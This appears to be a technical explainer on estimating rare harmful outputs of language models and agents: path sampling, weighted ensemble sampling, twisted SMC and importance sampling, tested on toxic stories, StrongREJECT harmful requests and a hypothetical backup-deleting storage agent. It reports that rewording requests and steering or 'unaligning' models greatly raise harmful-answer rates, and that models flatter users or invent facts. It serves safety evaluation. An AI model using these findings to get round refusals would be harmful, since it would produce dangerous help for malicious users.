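The constant $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible completion, so it can't be computed directly, but it cancels in the acceptance rule.

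With $\lambda = -1$, if one text scores ten points higher than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Texts with the same score keep their original proportions, so the difficult texts in the sample are typical of the difficult texts that the model would write unprompted, whereas a red team's examples may not be.

The walk rarely reaches the tail if the tilt is weak, but with strong tilts Dorman and colleagues often found it stuck on a single extreme text, because nearly every change lowered the score and the program rejected it. As a rule of thumb, they suggest tilts of up to about $10^{-m}$ when the extreme scores are around $10^m$. For the readability index that would be 0.1, which makes the most difficult texts only a few times more common than usual. Reaching the far tail of readability therefore takes stronger tilts, which make the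 walk more likely to get stuck.

### Combining the samples

Samples from a weak tilt describe ordinary texts well, and samples from a strong tilt describe the tail. The multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR), a method from computational chemistry, combines them into one estimate of the original distribution. It treats all $N$ samples as a single pool, of which $N_k$ came from the tilt $\lambda_k$, and divides each text's original probability by its probability in the pool. The original probability cancels again, and the estimated chance that a score falls in a range $D$ is

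$$\hat P(\phi \in D) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\mathbf{1}[\phi(x_n)\in D]}{\sum_k N_k\, e^{-\lambda_k\phi(x_n)}/\hat Z_k},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The unknown constants come from the same samples:

$$\hat Z_j = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{e^{-\lambda_j\phi(x_n)}}{\sum_k N_k\, e^{-\lambda_k\phi(x_n)}/\hat Z_k}.$$

Each constant depends on all the others, so the computer starts from a guess and recalculates until the values stop changing. For untilted samples $Z$ is exactly 1, which fixes the scale. (The paper gives the share of each tilt in the pool as $1/N_k$, apparently a misprint for $N_k/N$, which these formulas use.)

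As an invented example, suppose the pool holds 1,000 ordinary samples and 1,000 from a tilt of −1 whose constant is 50. A text that scores 10 then has a weight of $1/(1000 + 1000\,e^{10}/50)$, or about 1/440,000. If the pool held only the 1,000 ordinary samples, its weight would be 1/1,000. The tilt makes such texts about 440 times as common as in ordinary sampling, and the smaller weight corrects for this.

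The estimate approaches the true distribution as the walks get longer, provided that neighbouring tilts produce overlapping scores. If there were a gap in the scores, the samples beyond it could not be weighted relative to the rest. Dorman and colleagues required an overlap of at least 0.03 on a standard measure, and their neighbouring tilts met that threshold.

### How far each method reached

The group gave direct sampling and path sampling about the same number of tokens for each measured quantity. A path-sampling step uses about half as many tokens as a fresh completion, because a random cut leaves about 50 of the 100 tokens to regenerate.

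| | Direct sampling | Path sampling with MBAR |
|---|---|---|
| Texts generated | 4.2 million | about 8 million, plus 200,000 direct samples |
| New tokens per text | 100 | about 50 in each step of the walk |
| Total tokens | about 4.2 × 10⁸ | slightly over 4 × 10⁸ |
| Lowest probability reached | about 1 in 4 million | about 1 in 100 trillion |

Ten walks ran towards high values of these totals and ten towards low values. Each walk took 40,000 steps at each of ten tilts. The tilts went from weakest to strongest so that every stage began from a text close to what the new tilt favoured, a method known as annealing. The group discarded the first 10% of the steps as unrepresentative. They checked each tilt with the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the spread between walks with the spread within them, and discarded any tilt where it reached 1.1. At that value, the variance of the walks'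 averages is about a tenth of the variance within a walk.

The lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* puts the rarest properties at one in a hundred trillion samples. For readability, direct sampling stayed within the range of the training stories, while path sampling went well beyond it. Dorman and colleagues describe the gain as a factor of $10^8$, based on roughly a million direct samples, but it is closer to $10^7$ if compared with the 8 million texts they generated. Both figures compare how rare a property each method could reach, and don't measure how much more efficient path sampling is at equal accuracy. Direct sampling can confirm the estimates only down to about one in a million. Estimates for rarer properties depend on the walks having converged.

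The far tail contained texts unlike anything in the training stories. In one, the rhinoceros has "a friend named Trurururu", and the other animals' names turn into the same syllable until "ru" repeats dozens of times. The readability index rises with the number of characters per word, so it rates this text as extremely difficult. The model also gives these texts a high probability, because after several repetitions of "ru", another "ru" is the likely next token. Among ordinary stories, the more difficult ones tend to be slightly less probable.

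Dorman and colleagues began counting repeated tokens after seeing such texts in their samples. They propose the count as a filter that takes little compute and could stop a bad completion before it is finished. Path sampling thus revealed a way to reach the tail that the definition of the index did not suggest. It also exposed a weakness in the index, which was meant to detect difficult prose but gave its highest scores to nonsense.

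### How reliable the tail estimates are

In the tail, path sampling gave much narrower error bars, relative to the estimate, than direct sampling. The group calculated them by resampling whole walks 100 times and repeating the analysis each time. With only ten walks in each direction, these bars show how much the walks differ but can't reveal a kind of text that all the walks missed. The Gelman–Rubin check has the same limitation. The group reports that walks with a strong tilt towards difficult text often got stuck in repetitive states. If all of them did, they would give similar results and could pass the check.

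Dorman and colleagues also tested whether the estimates had settled by comparing results from the first half of each stage with those from the whole stage. Most changed little, but some in the tails changed by nearly 100% of the final estimate. They concede that longer walks may change the tail results substantially, but think the current ones are likely to be of the right order of magnitude. The comparison doesn't fully support this, because a change of that size could mean that the first-half estimate was either about twice the final one or close to zero. If it was close to zero, the estimate had risen many times over and might still be rising.

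Path sampling with shorter walks again reached further than direct sampling in nearly every case on four other prompts. It failed in the lower tail for one prompt, which the group thinks may need a different sequence of tilts. They add that nobody could choose tilts by hand for a large number of prompts.

### Whether the method carries over to larger models

Dorman and colleagues argue that the method also works for larger models. The mathematics is the same for a model of any size, and the sampler needs only completions. Outside researchers could therefore run it on a commercial model without access to its weights, provided the company's interface let them continue a text from an arbitrary cut. The group's histograms took about a billion tokens, which they compare to what Google's Gemini models process worldwide in about a second. They have not yet tried the method on a larger model, and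 their slides from July 2026 list a safety metric on one as future work.

Research on a different problem provides an indirect test. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, wanted better answers to mathematics and coding questions, and they sampled from the model's distribution raised to a power, $p(x)^\alpha$. This is the tilted distribution for log-probability, because choosing $\phi = \ln p$ gives

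$$e^{-\lambda \ln p(x)}\,p(x) = p(x)^{1-\lambda},$$

and their setting of $\alpha = 4$ corresponds to $\lambda = -3$. They also cut at a random token and regenerate, though they make the proposals with a sharper version of the model and correct for it in the acceptance rule. With a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, nearly 1,000 times the size of TinyStories-8M, accuracy on a standard set of problems rose from 49.6% to 74.8%.

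The move therefore works on much larger models, at least for answers of several hundred tokens. But a rise in accuracy doesn't show that the samples follow the intended distribution, which a probability estimate requires. Karan and Du warn that the number of steps before a walk settles may grow exponentially, especially for long texts. To avoid starting far from the target, they build the answer in blocks of 192 tokens and take ten steps after adding each block. Even so, they generate 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for answers averaging 679 tokens, and the total number generated grows with the square of the answer's length. By their formula, one answer of 100,000 tokens would require generating as many tokens as 1,300 ordinary answers of that length.

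Later results on longer answers are less encouraging. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, applied the same sampler to models with four and eight billion parameters. It helped on the standard problems but gave no consistent gain on harder competition problems, where answers could run to 8,192 tokens. In these long answers, the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Like the "ru" texts, repetitive answers can be highly probable under the model, so a tilt towards probable text may favour them.

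The steps of a walk cannot run in parallel, which is a serious obstacle for agents. *Power-SMC* (2026) points out that each step regenerates everything after the cut, so if a run takes an hour, an average step takes half an hour. At that rate, the 400,000 steps of one walk in the TinyStories experiment would take 23 years, however many computers were available. The method would be practical only if agents needed far fewer steps, and nothing in the published results suggests that they would.

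### Harms that either happen or don't

The tilt hardly helps when a safety judgement is yes or no, as most are. If $\phi$ is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a safe one, all safe texts have the same score, so the program accepts every move between them and nothing guides the walk towards harmful texts. Until the walk reaches a harmful text, it is no better than direct sampling.

Dorman and colleagues concede this and recommend a proxy score that rises gradually and correlates with the harm, such as a count of words that suggest unsafe text. For the storage agent, the proxy could be the number of backup files moved. The final estimate can still refer to the real harm, because the walk follows the proxy but a judge labels the sampled runs, and the MBAR formula adds up the weights of those labelled harmful. This works only if the proxy leads the walk to every important kind of harmful run. The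 "ru" texts show how it might instead lead to harmless runs with high scores.

### Why early decisions are hard to change

A regenerated ending replaces everything after the cut, so the walk can't change an early token and keep what followed. Dorman and colleagues give two reasons why this makes early changes rare, even in texts of 100 tokens. First, few cuts fall early enough, since changing the fifth token requires a cut in the first 5% of the text. Second, an early cut discards nearly everything that made the score extreme, so the new ending will probably be ordinary and the program will reject it. The sampled texts therefore resemble one another most at their beginnings.

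Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) analyse the first reason mathematically in *Reasoning with Sampling*, which has the same main title as Karan and Du's earlier paper. In their simplified model, a text is a path through a tree with a few real decisions, and all paths are about equally probable. If the first decision comes at token $b$ of $T$, a walk with random cuts needs a number of steps at least proportional to $T/b$. They propose cutting where the model's uncertainty about the next token jumps, and correct the acceptance rule for the uneven choice of cuts. The number of steps then grows only with the number of decisions. On the mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of the model Karan and Du used from 73.1% to 79.0%. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) also cut near uncertain tokens in *Sample Where You Struggle*. Their sampler ran up to 12.6 times faster, but it is only approximate because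 it leaves out part of the correction.

Choosing better cut points does not remove the second obstacle, which is that nearly all new endings in a search for rare failures are safe, so the program would reject them. In the tree model, the program usually accepts a new ending because it is about as good as the old one.

None of these papers applies the walk to an agent, but the storage example suggests what would happen. Suppose the walk has found a run that ends in the deletion, and the program accepts only new runs that also end in it. A proposal's chance of success is then the committor at the cut. In the invented figures, this is one in five after the snapshots reach the temporary directory at step 140, and about one in a million before the faulty summary at step 120. Nearly all accepted changes would therefore come after step 140 and leave the summary as it was. Of 188 possible cuts, 120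 fall early enough to change the summary, so the walk would need about 1.6 million proposals to find an accident with a different early history, while direct sampling would need about a million runs. A smooth proxy would reduce this problem, but the walk could still produce thousands of accidents that all begin with the same faulty summary.

Dorman and colleagues suggest two remedies that they have not yet tested. One is to run walks at several tilts in parallel and let them exchange texts. A weakly tilted walk can change its early tokens freely and pass the result to a more strongly tilted one, which helps if the tilts form a gradual path to the event. The other is to use a model that can fill in the middle of a text, so that it can rewrite an early passage and keep the ending. This is less promising for an agent, because the later tool outputs are real responses to its earlier actions.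 If the agent leaves a folder in place in the new passage, the old ending can't show that folder being removed from the temporary directory.

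## Weighted ensemble sampling: copying promising partial outputs

Weighted ensemble sampling generates thousands of texts in parallel, whereas transition path sampling revises one finished text at a time. At intervals, a program copies some of the unfinished texts and drops others. Gary Huber and Sangtae Kim introduced weighted ensemble sampling in 1996 to simulate proteins binding to one another. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applied it to language models to estimate how often a fixed prompt leads to a toxic story or to real help with a harmful request.

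Weighted ensemble sampling pauses all runs at fixed checkpoints, such as every fourth token, regardless of how far each has moved toward the event. Forward flux sampling needs a stable initial state for failed trials to return to. Agents lack such a state, and the weighted ensemble does not need one.

### One round with eight partial outputs

The user chooses the checkpoints and the number $N$ of partial outputs to keep. Each partial output has a weight, the share of the total probability that it represents, and all start at $1/N$. Every round has three steps:

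1. Propagation: the model continues each partial output to the next checkpoint, drawing tokens with its ordinary probabilities. The weights stay the same.
2. Binning: the program computes the order parameter for each partial output and puts those with similar values in the same bin.
3. Resampling: the program divides the $N$ places among the occupied bins. Liu and colleagues divide them equally. If bin $b$ has total weight $W_b$ and receives $n_b$ places, the program fills them by drawing from the bin's members in proportion to their weights. It can draw the same member several times. Each copy then gets the weight $W_b/n_b$, so the bin's total does not change.

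After the last checkpoint, the model finishes every output and a judge scores each one. The estimate of $p$ is the sum of the weights of the harmful outputs.

Suppose there are eight partial outputs, each with weight 1/8. The order parameter puts seven in bin A and one, which looks more promising, in bin B. Each bin has four places, so the program draws four copies from A's seven members and makes four copies of B's only member. Each bin's total weight is divided equally among its copies, so each copy in A has weight 7/8 ÷ 4 = 7/32, and each copy in B has weight 1/8 ÷ 4 = 1/32. If two of B's copies and none of A's reach the event, the estimated probability of the event is 2/32, or 1/16.

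The benefit of copying depends on whether the order parameter identifies the right output. Suppose that B's member has a committor of one half and A's seven members cannot reach the event, so the correct estimate for these eight is 1/16. Continuing them without copying would give 1/8 half the time and 0 otherwise. Now suppose that a misleading order parameter put a hopeless output alone in B and left the promising one in A with six hopeless ones. Half of the places would go to copies of the hopeless output in B, and the promising one would often not be drawn from A.

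| Grouping | Average estimate | Typical error | Chance of estimating zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising output alone in B | 1/16 | 1/32 | 6% |
| No copying | 1/16 | 1/16 | 50% |
| Hopeless output alone in B | 1/16 | about 1/9 | 74% |

### Why the bins cannot bias the estimate

All three averages in the table are correct, and this holds for any order parameter. Chemists proved it for a broad class of random processes in 2010, and Liu and colleagues give a version for language models. The proof follows one quantity through the run, the sum of each partial output's weight times its committor:

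$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, q(x_i).$$

At the start every output is empty, so every committor equals $p$ and $S = p$. At the end each committor is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a safe one, so $S$ is the estimate. We still need to show that propagation and resampling leave $S$ unchanged on average.

Propagation leaves the weights alone, and the committor of a partial output is the average of its possible values at the next checkpoint, by the recursion given earlier. In resampling, output $i$ has the chance $w_i/W_b$ of filling each of the $n_b$ places in its bin, and each copy has the weight $W_b/n_b$. The expected total weight of its copies is therefore

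$$n_b \times \frac{w_i}{W_b} \times \frac{W_b}{n_b} = w_i,$$

which is the weight it had before. The bins and the number of places cancel. The user may even change the order parameter partway through a run, provided that each choice uses only what has happened so far and that every occupied bin keeps at least one copy. Unbiased means correct on average over many repetitions, however, and most single runs can still be far too low, as in the last row of the table.

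### How the bins determine the error

For large $N$ the variance of the estimate is about $\sigma^2/N$, where

$$\sigma^2 = U_0 + \sum_{k}\sum_{b} \frac{\pi_{k,b}^2}{\alpha_{k,b}}\,H_{k,b}.$$

The first term, $U_0$, is the variance of the committor at the first checkpoint, and the choice of bins does not affect it. In the sum, $\pi_{k,b}$ is the probability that an ordinary output falls in bin $b$ at checkpoint $k$, and $\alpha_{k,b}$ is the share of the $N$ places that the bin receives. $H_{k,b}$ is the variance of the committor at the next checkpoint among outputs now in the bin. A bin therefore adds a lot of error if it has a high probability, receives few places and contains outputs whose committors will vary widely at the next checkpoint.

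A good order parameter groups outputs with similar committors. It need not predict the committor, and reversing its scale makes no difference. The gain over direct sampling is how many times fewer texts are needed for the same accuracy. For direct sampling $\sigma^2$ is $p(1-p)$, so the gain is $p(1-p)/\sigma^2$. If the bins carry no information about the committor, resampling only duplicates some outputs and drops others by chance, and the gain falls below 1.

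Adding bins does not necessarily reduce the variance. If places are divided equally among the bins, doubling the number of bins halves each bin's share, so the variance falls only if the sum of $\pi_{k,b}^2 H_{k,b}$ falls by more than half. The best division would give each bin places in proportion to $\pi_{k,b}\sqrt{H_{k,b}}$, but nobody knows $H_{k,b}$ in advance. The variance formula also assumes fixed bins. Some bins in the experiments depended on the sampled texts, so Liu and colleagues treat the formula as an approximation.

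### Toxic stories

The first experiments used TinyStories-33M, a slightly larger relative of the model that Dorman and colleagues studied. Each run kept 14,336 partial texts, with a checkpoint every four tokens and a total length of 20 tokens. The event was a toxicity score above a set threshold, as measured by a separate classifier. For a prompt about a girl who tries to open an old cabinet, about a million direct samples gave a reference probability of $1.24\times10^{-5}$.

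The group compared three kinds of order parameter. The first was the classifier's toxicity score for the unfinished text. The second, a control, assigned texts to bins at random. The third used the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. In the most consistent version of the third kind, they averaged the final layer's numbers over all the tokens written so far, compressed the result to 32 numbers and sorted the texts into 12 clusters, then switched to the toxicity score at token 8. They reasoned that a four-token text seldom contains anything for the classifier to detect, whereas earlier research had found signs of a response's eventual safety in a model's internal state after only a few tokens.

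The table gives the results over repeated runs. The direct-sampling figures are calculated from the reference probability, for the same number of texts.

| Order parameter | Estimate and spread between runs (× 10⁻⁵) | Runs that gave zero | Final texts above the threshold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct sampling) | 1.24 ± 2.94 | 84% | 0.001% | 1 |
| Random bins | 2.14 ± 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.1% | 0.18 |
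| Toxicity score | 1.86 ± 4.79 | 5.9% | 97.3% | 0.38 |
| Internal representation, then score | 1.29 ± 2.00 | 2.9% | 76.7% | 2.16 |

The toxicity score is the order parameter that most people would try first, but by these figures, a tester using it would need 2.6 times as many texts as with direct sampling to reach the same accuracy. The failure would also be hard to notice, since nearly every final text was toxic and few runs produced no toxic texts. A standard check, the effective sample size, did not reveal it either. This check converts unevenly weighted hits into an equivalent number of equally weighted ones, and it came to about 750, which for independent texts would mean an error of around 4%. But many of the toxic texts were copies that shared the same beginning, so the actual spread was nearly four times the true probability.

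Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result to the score being uninformative early in a text. This probably distorts the estimate through the copies' weights. At the first checkpoint, the less toxic half of the partial texts goes into roughly one bin, which includes many stories that will turn toxic later. With a dozen bins in use, each copy in that bin has a weight about 34 times the probability of the toxic event. In most runs these copies end harmlessly and the estimate is too low, but occasionally one turns toxic and the estimate is many times too high.

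A gain of 2.16 is modest, and smaller than the gain from forward flux sampling on either genetic switch. Estimating this probability with a 10% error would take about 3.7 million texts instead of 8.1 million, and a single run of 14,336 texts still has a typical error of 1.6 times the true value. Texts of 20 tokens allow only four rounds of resampling, so longer outputs might benefit more, but these experiments can't show whether they would.

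Liu and colleagues put more emphasis on how close the average over all runs came to the reference. One variant came within 1.0%, but this must be partly luck. The reference is uncertain by 28% because it is based on about 13 toxic texts, and the average of 40 runs with this much spread is uncertain by about a quarter. The spread between runs is better evidence, though it is also imprecise for the random bins, because only three or four of their runs found any toxic text.

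Results were similar on three other prompts. Random bins always did worse than direct sampling, with gains of 0.15 to 0.33 across the four prompts. The toxicity score alone had a gain below 1 on two of the four, while the selected internal representations had gains above 1 on all four. But the group tried 16 representations with several switching points and found no single best choice. They identified which ones worked by comparing them with a million direct samples, a reference that a tester would not have when the probability is unknown.

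The group also tried to measure the quality of the bins from a run's own output, by estimating how much each checkpoint adds to the variance. Bins based on internal representations scored better than bins based on the toxicity score. Random bins scored zero, the best possible score, at every checkpoint, because a run with no toxic texts shows no variation in outcome. Liu and colleagues warn against reading this as low variance. The measure is therefore useful only for comparing order parameters that find the event.

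### Learning the committor with twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Bins make it possible to use weighted ensemble sampling without knowing the committor. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) had earlier tried to learn it in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. They train a function, called a twist, to estimate the finished text's expected score from a partial text. If harmful texts score 1 and safe texts score 0, this expected score is the committor.

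Someone who knew the committor exactly could change the model's probability for each token from $P(a_t \mid h_t)$ to

$$P(a_t \mid h_t)\,\frac{q(h_{t+1})}{q(h_t)}.$$

For text alone, the committor recursion guarantees that these new probabilities add up to 1. A continuation that doubles the chance of harm becomes twice as likely, and one that makes harm impossible never occurs. Every finished text is then harmful, and each kind of harmful text appears in its correct proportion. Multiplying the ratios along a whole text cancels every committor except the last, which is 1, and the first, which is $p$. Every harmful text is therefore $1/p$ times as likely as before, so comparing the old and new probabilities of a single harmful text would give $p$.

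A learned twist is only approximate, so the sampler extends a population of partial texts and weights each one to correct for the changed probabilities. It then copies texts with large weights and drops those with small ones. The weighted ensemble also resamples partial texts, but it never changes the model's token probabilities and requires no training.

Training is difficult when the event is rare. In the toxic-story comparison, Liu and colleagues allowed twisted sequential Monte Carlo 10,240 texts for training and 4,096 for the estimate, the same total as for the weighted ensemble. The unaltered model has about a one-in-eight chance of producing any sufficiently toxic text in 10,240 attempts. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) also describes how the training signal is sparse and uninformative when the base model seldom produces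 the target. Its remedy is to retrain the base model repeatedly to bring it closer to the target, which makes the twist easier to learn.

For the cabinet prompt, twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave an estimate of $1.37\times10^{-5}$, close to the reference, with a spread of $4.31\times10^{-5}$, about twice that of the best weighted ensemble. The formula for the gain gives 0.47 if the training texts are counted and 1.6 if they aren't. Training may therefore be worthwhile when sampling the same prompt many times, but for one estimate on this budget, direct sampling would have been better.

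In August 2026, four of the five researchers behind the weighted-ensemble study (Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng) released a successor called Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo. "Adaptive multilevel" refers to an established splitting technique, which *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes in its general form. Like forward flux sampling, it reaches a rare event through a series of rising levels and multiplies the probabilities of passing from each level to the next. The program sets each level using the latest scores, so that a reasonable share of the samples passes. It discards the rest, copies the survivors and randomly alters the copies so that they differ. With such a series, training for twists could begin with mildly toxic texts, which are common enough to learn from, and raise the threshold gradually.

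Liu and colleagues class the successor among the methods that must learn a proposal. Their tests of the weighted ensemble used only the 2024 version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo, so the results don't show which of the group's two methods is better.

### Harmful requests to a larger model

The group also tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful questions. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it would help a malicious user. Answers ran to 256 tokens, with a checkpoint every 16 tokens. At token 96, the method switched from the internal representation to the harm score. The group chose the final-layer average in advance, based on its results on the stories, so this is a fairer test of the order parameter.

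For requests about disinformation, hate and illegal goods, 10,000 direct samples put the probability of a harmful answer at 2.59%, 3.79% and 0.25%. Each method then had 1,024 samples and five repetitions. The weighted ensemble's average estimates differed from these references by 14% to 26% when it used internal representations and by 32% to 61% when it used only the harm score. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo was off by 54% to 100% and found no harmful answers in the rarest category. LMTailRisk, the method from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, samples from deliberately unsafe versions of the model and was off by 31% to 129%. The weighted ensemble also took less time than these two methods because it needed no training.

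The comparison leaves out direct sampling with the same 1,024 answers. Its expected spread would be 0.50 percentage points for disinformation, against 0.52 for the weighted ensemble, and 0.60 for hate, against 0.76. The weighted ensemble was clearly ahead only for illegal goods, where its spread was 0.07 and direct sampling's would be 0.16. All the weighted ensemble's figures come from just five runs. The method also did little to raise the share of harmful answers in the two more common categories. In the disinformation test, 2.9% of its final answers were harmful, hardly more than the model's ordinary rate, and in the hate test the share was below the ordinary rate.

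Splitting helps little when an event happens once in 30 or 40 attempts, so the first two categories are a weak test of it. The results may also have little bearing on the chatbots that people use. Liu and colleagues describe the model as safety-aligned, but the identifier they give is for Meta's base model, not the version trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

Only someone with access to the model's weights can see its internal representations. An outside tester could use the harm score alone, with the drawbacks seen in the stories. Alternatively, the tester could group partial texts with a separate text-embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Liu and colleagues suggest this second option but have not tested it.

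### When the definition of harm changes

A company may decide after a test that its definition of harm was too narrow. Because the weighted ensemble draws every token from the original model, the finished outputs and their weights are a valid sample for any event. The tester only has to judge the stored outputs again and add up the weights of those that are harmful under the new rule. The estimate is still unbiased, because the proof holds for any bins, including those designed for another purpose. This could save a lot of computation when agent runs are long. For example, if the company with the storage agent later decided that moving a backup without permission is also a violation, it could search the logs it already has.

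Samples from a proposal are harder to reuse. An ideal proposal for the old definition produces only outputs that are harmful under that definition, so it never produces the newly added kind, and no reweighting can supply what is missing. Real proposals usually leave the new outputs some probability, but perhaps very little. Let $\rho$ be the share of the new event's probability that comes from the added outputs, and $\eta$ the probability that the old proposal gives them. With $N$ samples, the relative error $e$ of the reused estimate then satisfies

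$$e^2 \ge \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\rho^2}{\eta} - 1\right),$$

which grows without limit as $\eta$ approaches zero.

Liu and colleagues tested this with the rhinoceros prompt from Dorman and colleagues. They sampled for a toxicity threshold of 5, then lowered it to 3 without generating new text. The lower threshold raised the reference probability from $4.39\times10^{-5}$ to $2.89\times10^{-4}$, so about 85% of the wider event's probability came from outputs that the original threshold excluded.

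| Method | Error of the average, original threshold | Error of the average, widened definition |
|---|---|---|
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 7.5% | 60.9% |
| LMTailRisk | 3.2% | 58.1% |
| Weighted ensemble, toxicity score | 0.6% | 14.1% |
| Weighted ensemble, internal representation then score | 3.7% | 1.2% |

Both proposal methods gave estimates of the wider event's probability that were well under half the reference value, as one would expect if they rarely produced mildly toxic texts. The weighted ensemble's estimate was close to the reference.

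This was a favourable case for reuse, because the added texts were milder examples of the same harm and scored similarly to the original ones. If the new definition also covered stories that reveal a person's address, bins based on toxicity would be almost useless for identifying which partial texts lead to such stories. The reused estimate would still be unbiased, but its error could be larger than that of direct sampling, as it was with random bins.

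## Estimating a safe model's failures from less safe versions of it

The random walk over texts and the weighted ensemble both search for the few harmful runs among the original model's many safe ones. Importance sampling instead draws runs from an altered model that often does harm, and reweights them. It needs no order parameter, but its accuracy depends on how closely the altered model's failures resemble the original's.

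### The weight of a run

Let $P$ stand for probabilities under the original model and $Q$ for probabilities under the altered one. If both models start from the same situations and work in the same environment, the probability of a run differs only in the agent's terms. Dividing one formula by the other gives the weight of the run:

$$w(\text{run}) = \frac{P(\text{run})}{Q(\text{run})} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{P(a_t \mid h_t)}{Q(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

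The probabilities of the starting situation and the environment's responses cancel, so the tester doesn't need to know, for example, how likely a colleague is to save a large file at step 171. Unlike the random walk over texts, the method requires the probability of every token under both models, so the tester usually needs their weights.

Multiplying and dividing by $Q(\text{run})$ shows why the weights give the right answer:

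$$p = \sum_{\text{harmful runs}} P(\text{run}) = \sum_{\text{harmful runs}} Q(\text{run})\,w(\text{run}).$$

The tester draws $N$ runs from the altered model, adds up the weights of the harmful ones and divides by $N$. The result is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful run that the original can.

Suppose the original storage agent moves the snapshots at step 140 with probability 0.01 and empties the temporary directory at step 188 with probability 0.2, while the altered agent takes these actions with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8. Together, these two steps multiply the weight by $(0.01/0.5) \times (0.2/0.8) = 0.005$. Each of the other 186 steps also multiplies the weight by a ratio, even if it has nothing to do with the accident.

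### Harmful answers from chat models

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to five safety-trained chat models, using 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The paper first shows that refusals are less reliable when a model is sampled repeatedly. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it generated 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

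The judge may have inflated these figures. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of the requests would appear to have a harmful answer through these errors alone. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests a false-alarm rate of at most about one in 50,000 on that model's answers. At that rate, false alarms would explain only a small part of the 74%.

To make harmful answers common, the group changed each model's internal activity while it ran, so that it refused less often. Harmful answers stay rare if the change is weak, but a strong change produces answers that the original model would hardly ever write, which makes the importance weights vary widely. For each model, a program used a tenth of the requests to pick the version likely to give the steadiest estimates, and the group then used that version for all the requests.

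With 1,000 answers per request from the altered model, most estimates were close to those from 10,000 direct samples. Across all its tests, the group reports that the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimated probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The group also estimated how often two models flattered the user or invented facts when asked harmless but leading questions. The method's advantage over direct sampling was larger for the rarer behaviour.

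The evidence is weaker for the rarest answers. At a probability of one in 10,000, the direct samples contain one harmful answer on average, so agreement with them proves little. The comparison also leaves out requests for which direct sampling found nothing. A request with a true probability of one in 100,000 would therefore enter it only in the roughly one case in ten where a harmful answer happened to turn up, and the reference would then be at least ten times too high. Some of the published estimates are far lower still, including one of $5\times10^{-12}$ for Phi-4, and no feasible amount of direct sampling could check them. (This is the method called LMTailRisk in the comparison with the weighted ensemble, which came closer to the reference values.)

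The group then asked another model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4 about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19%. Direct sampling confirmed the general effect. In 100 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B produced at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their most dangerous rewordings. Even an exact probability for one wording would be a poor guide to the risk from users who word the request differently.

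### Routes to harm that the altered model misses

An altered model may do harm constantly and still give bad estimates. Yang and colleagues split the error into two parts. If a share $r$ of the altered model's runs are harmful, the relative error $e$ of an estimate from $N$ runs satisfies

$$e^2 = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{D}{r}\right], \qquad D = \sum_{\text{harmful runs}} \frac{P(\text{run}\mid\text{harm})^2}{Q(\text{run}\mid\text{harm})} - 1.$$

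The first part shrinks as harm becomes more common. The second measures how differently the two models distribute their harmful runs. It is zero if they fail in the same ways in the same proportions, and very large if the altered model rarely fails in a way that is common among the original's failures.

In the earlier storage example, nine in ten of the original agent's accidents follow a shortened rule and the rest follow a mistyped folder name. Suppose the altered agent has an accident in half of its runs, but a shortened rule precedes only one in 10,000 of those accidents. A test of 1,000 runs then produces about 500 accidents, and in 19 of 20 such tests all of them involve mistyped names. The estimate from those tests is a tenth of the true value. In the remaining tests, a single run with a shortened rule carries so much weight that the estimate is about 18 times the true value. The average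 estimate over many tests is correct, as the theory predicts, but the relative error of a single test is about 400%.

A tester who ran this experiment once would probably see no warning. The 500 accidents might all have similar weights, so the effective sample size could be high. Yang and colleagues check the effective sample size while building their altered models, but they stress that it can't show whether some route is missing.

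Their method, iterative unalignment, retrains a copy of the model in small steps. Each step rewards a signal that tends to accompany the event and penalises departures from the original model's token probabilities. They argue that the signal should be present in every run where the event could occur, even if it also appears in harmless runs, because those only waste samples. For the storage agent, "deletes any folder" would be a better signal than "deletes a folder with a mistyped name".

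A small test of this advice used one altered model, trained to write the word "connect", to estimate the probabilities of five different events. The error was lowest when the event only required that word to appear. It was higher when other words could also satisfy the event, which meant that training had covered only some of the ways it could happen, and when the event required further words in addition to "connect".

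Mean squared error, the standard measure of accuracy, can hide severe underestimates, because an estimate that is far too low has a relative error of at most 100%, whereas one that is ten times too high has an error of 900%. The estimates for one word, with a probability of about one in ten billion, were scattered, mostly too low, and the worst of any word shown, yet by mean squared error that word showed the largest improvement over direct sampling. Yang and colleagues therefore measure error in factors of ten, and require 95% of repeated estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value.

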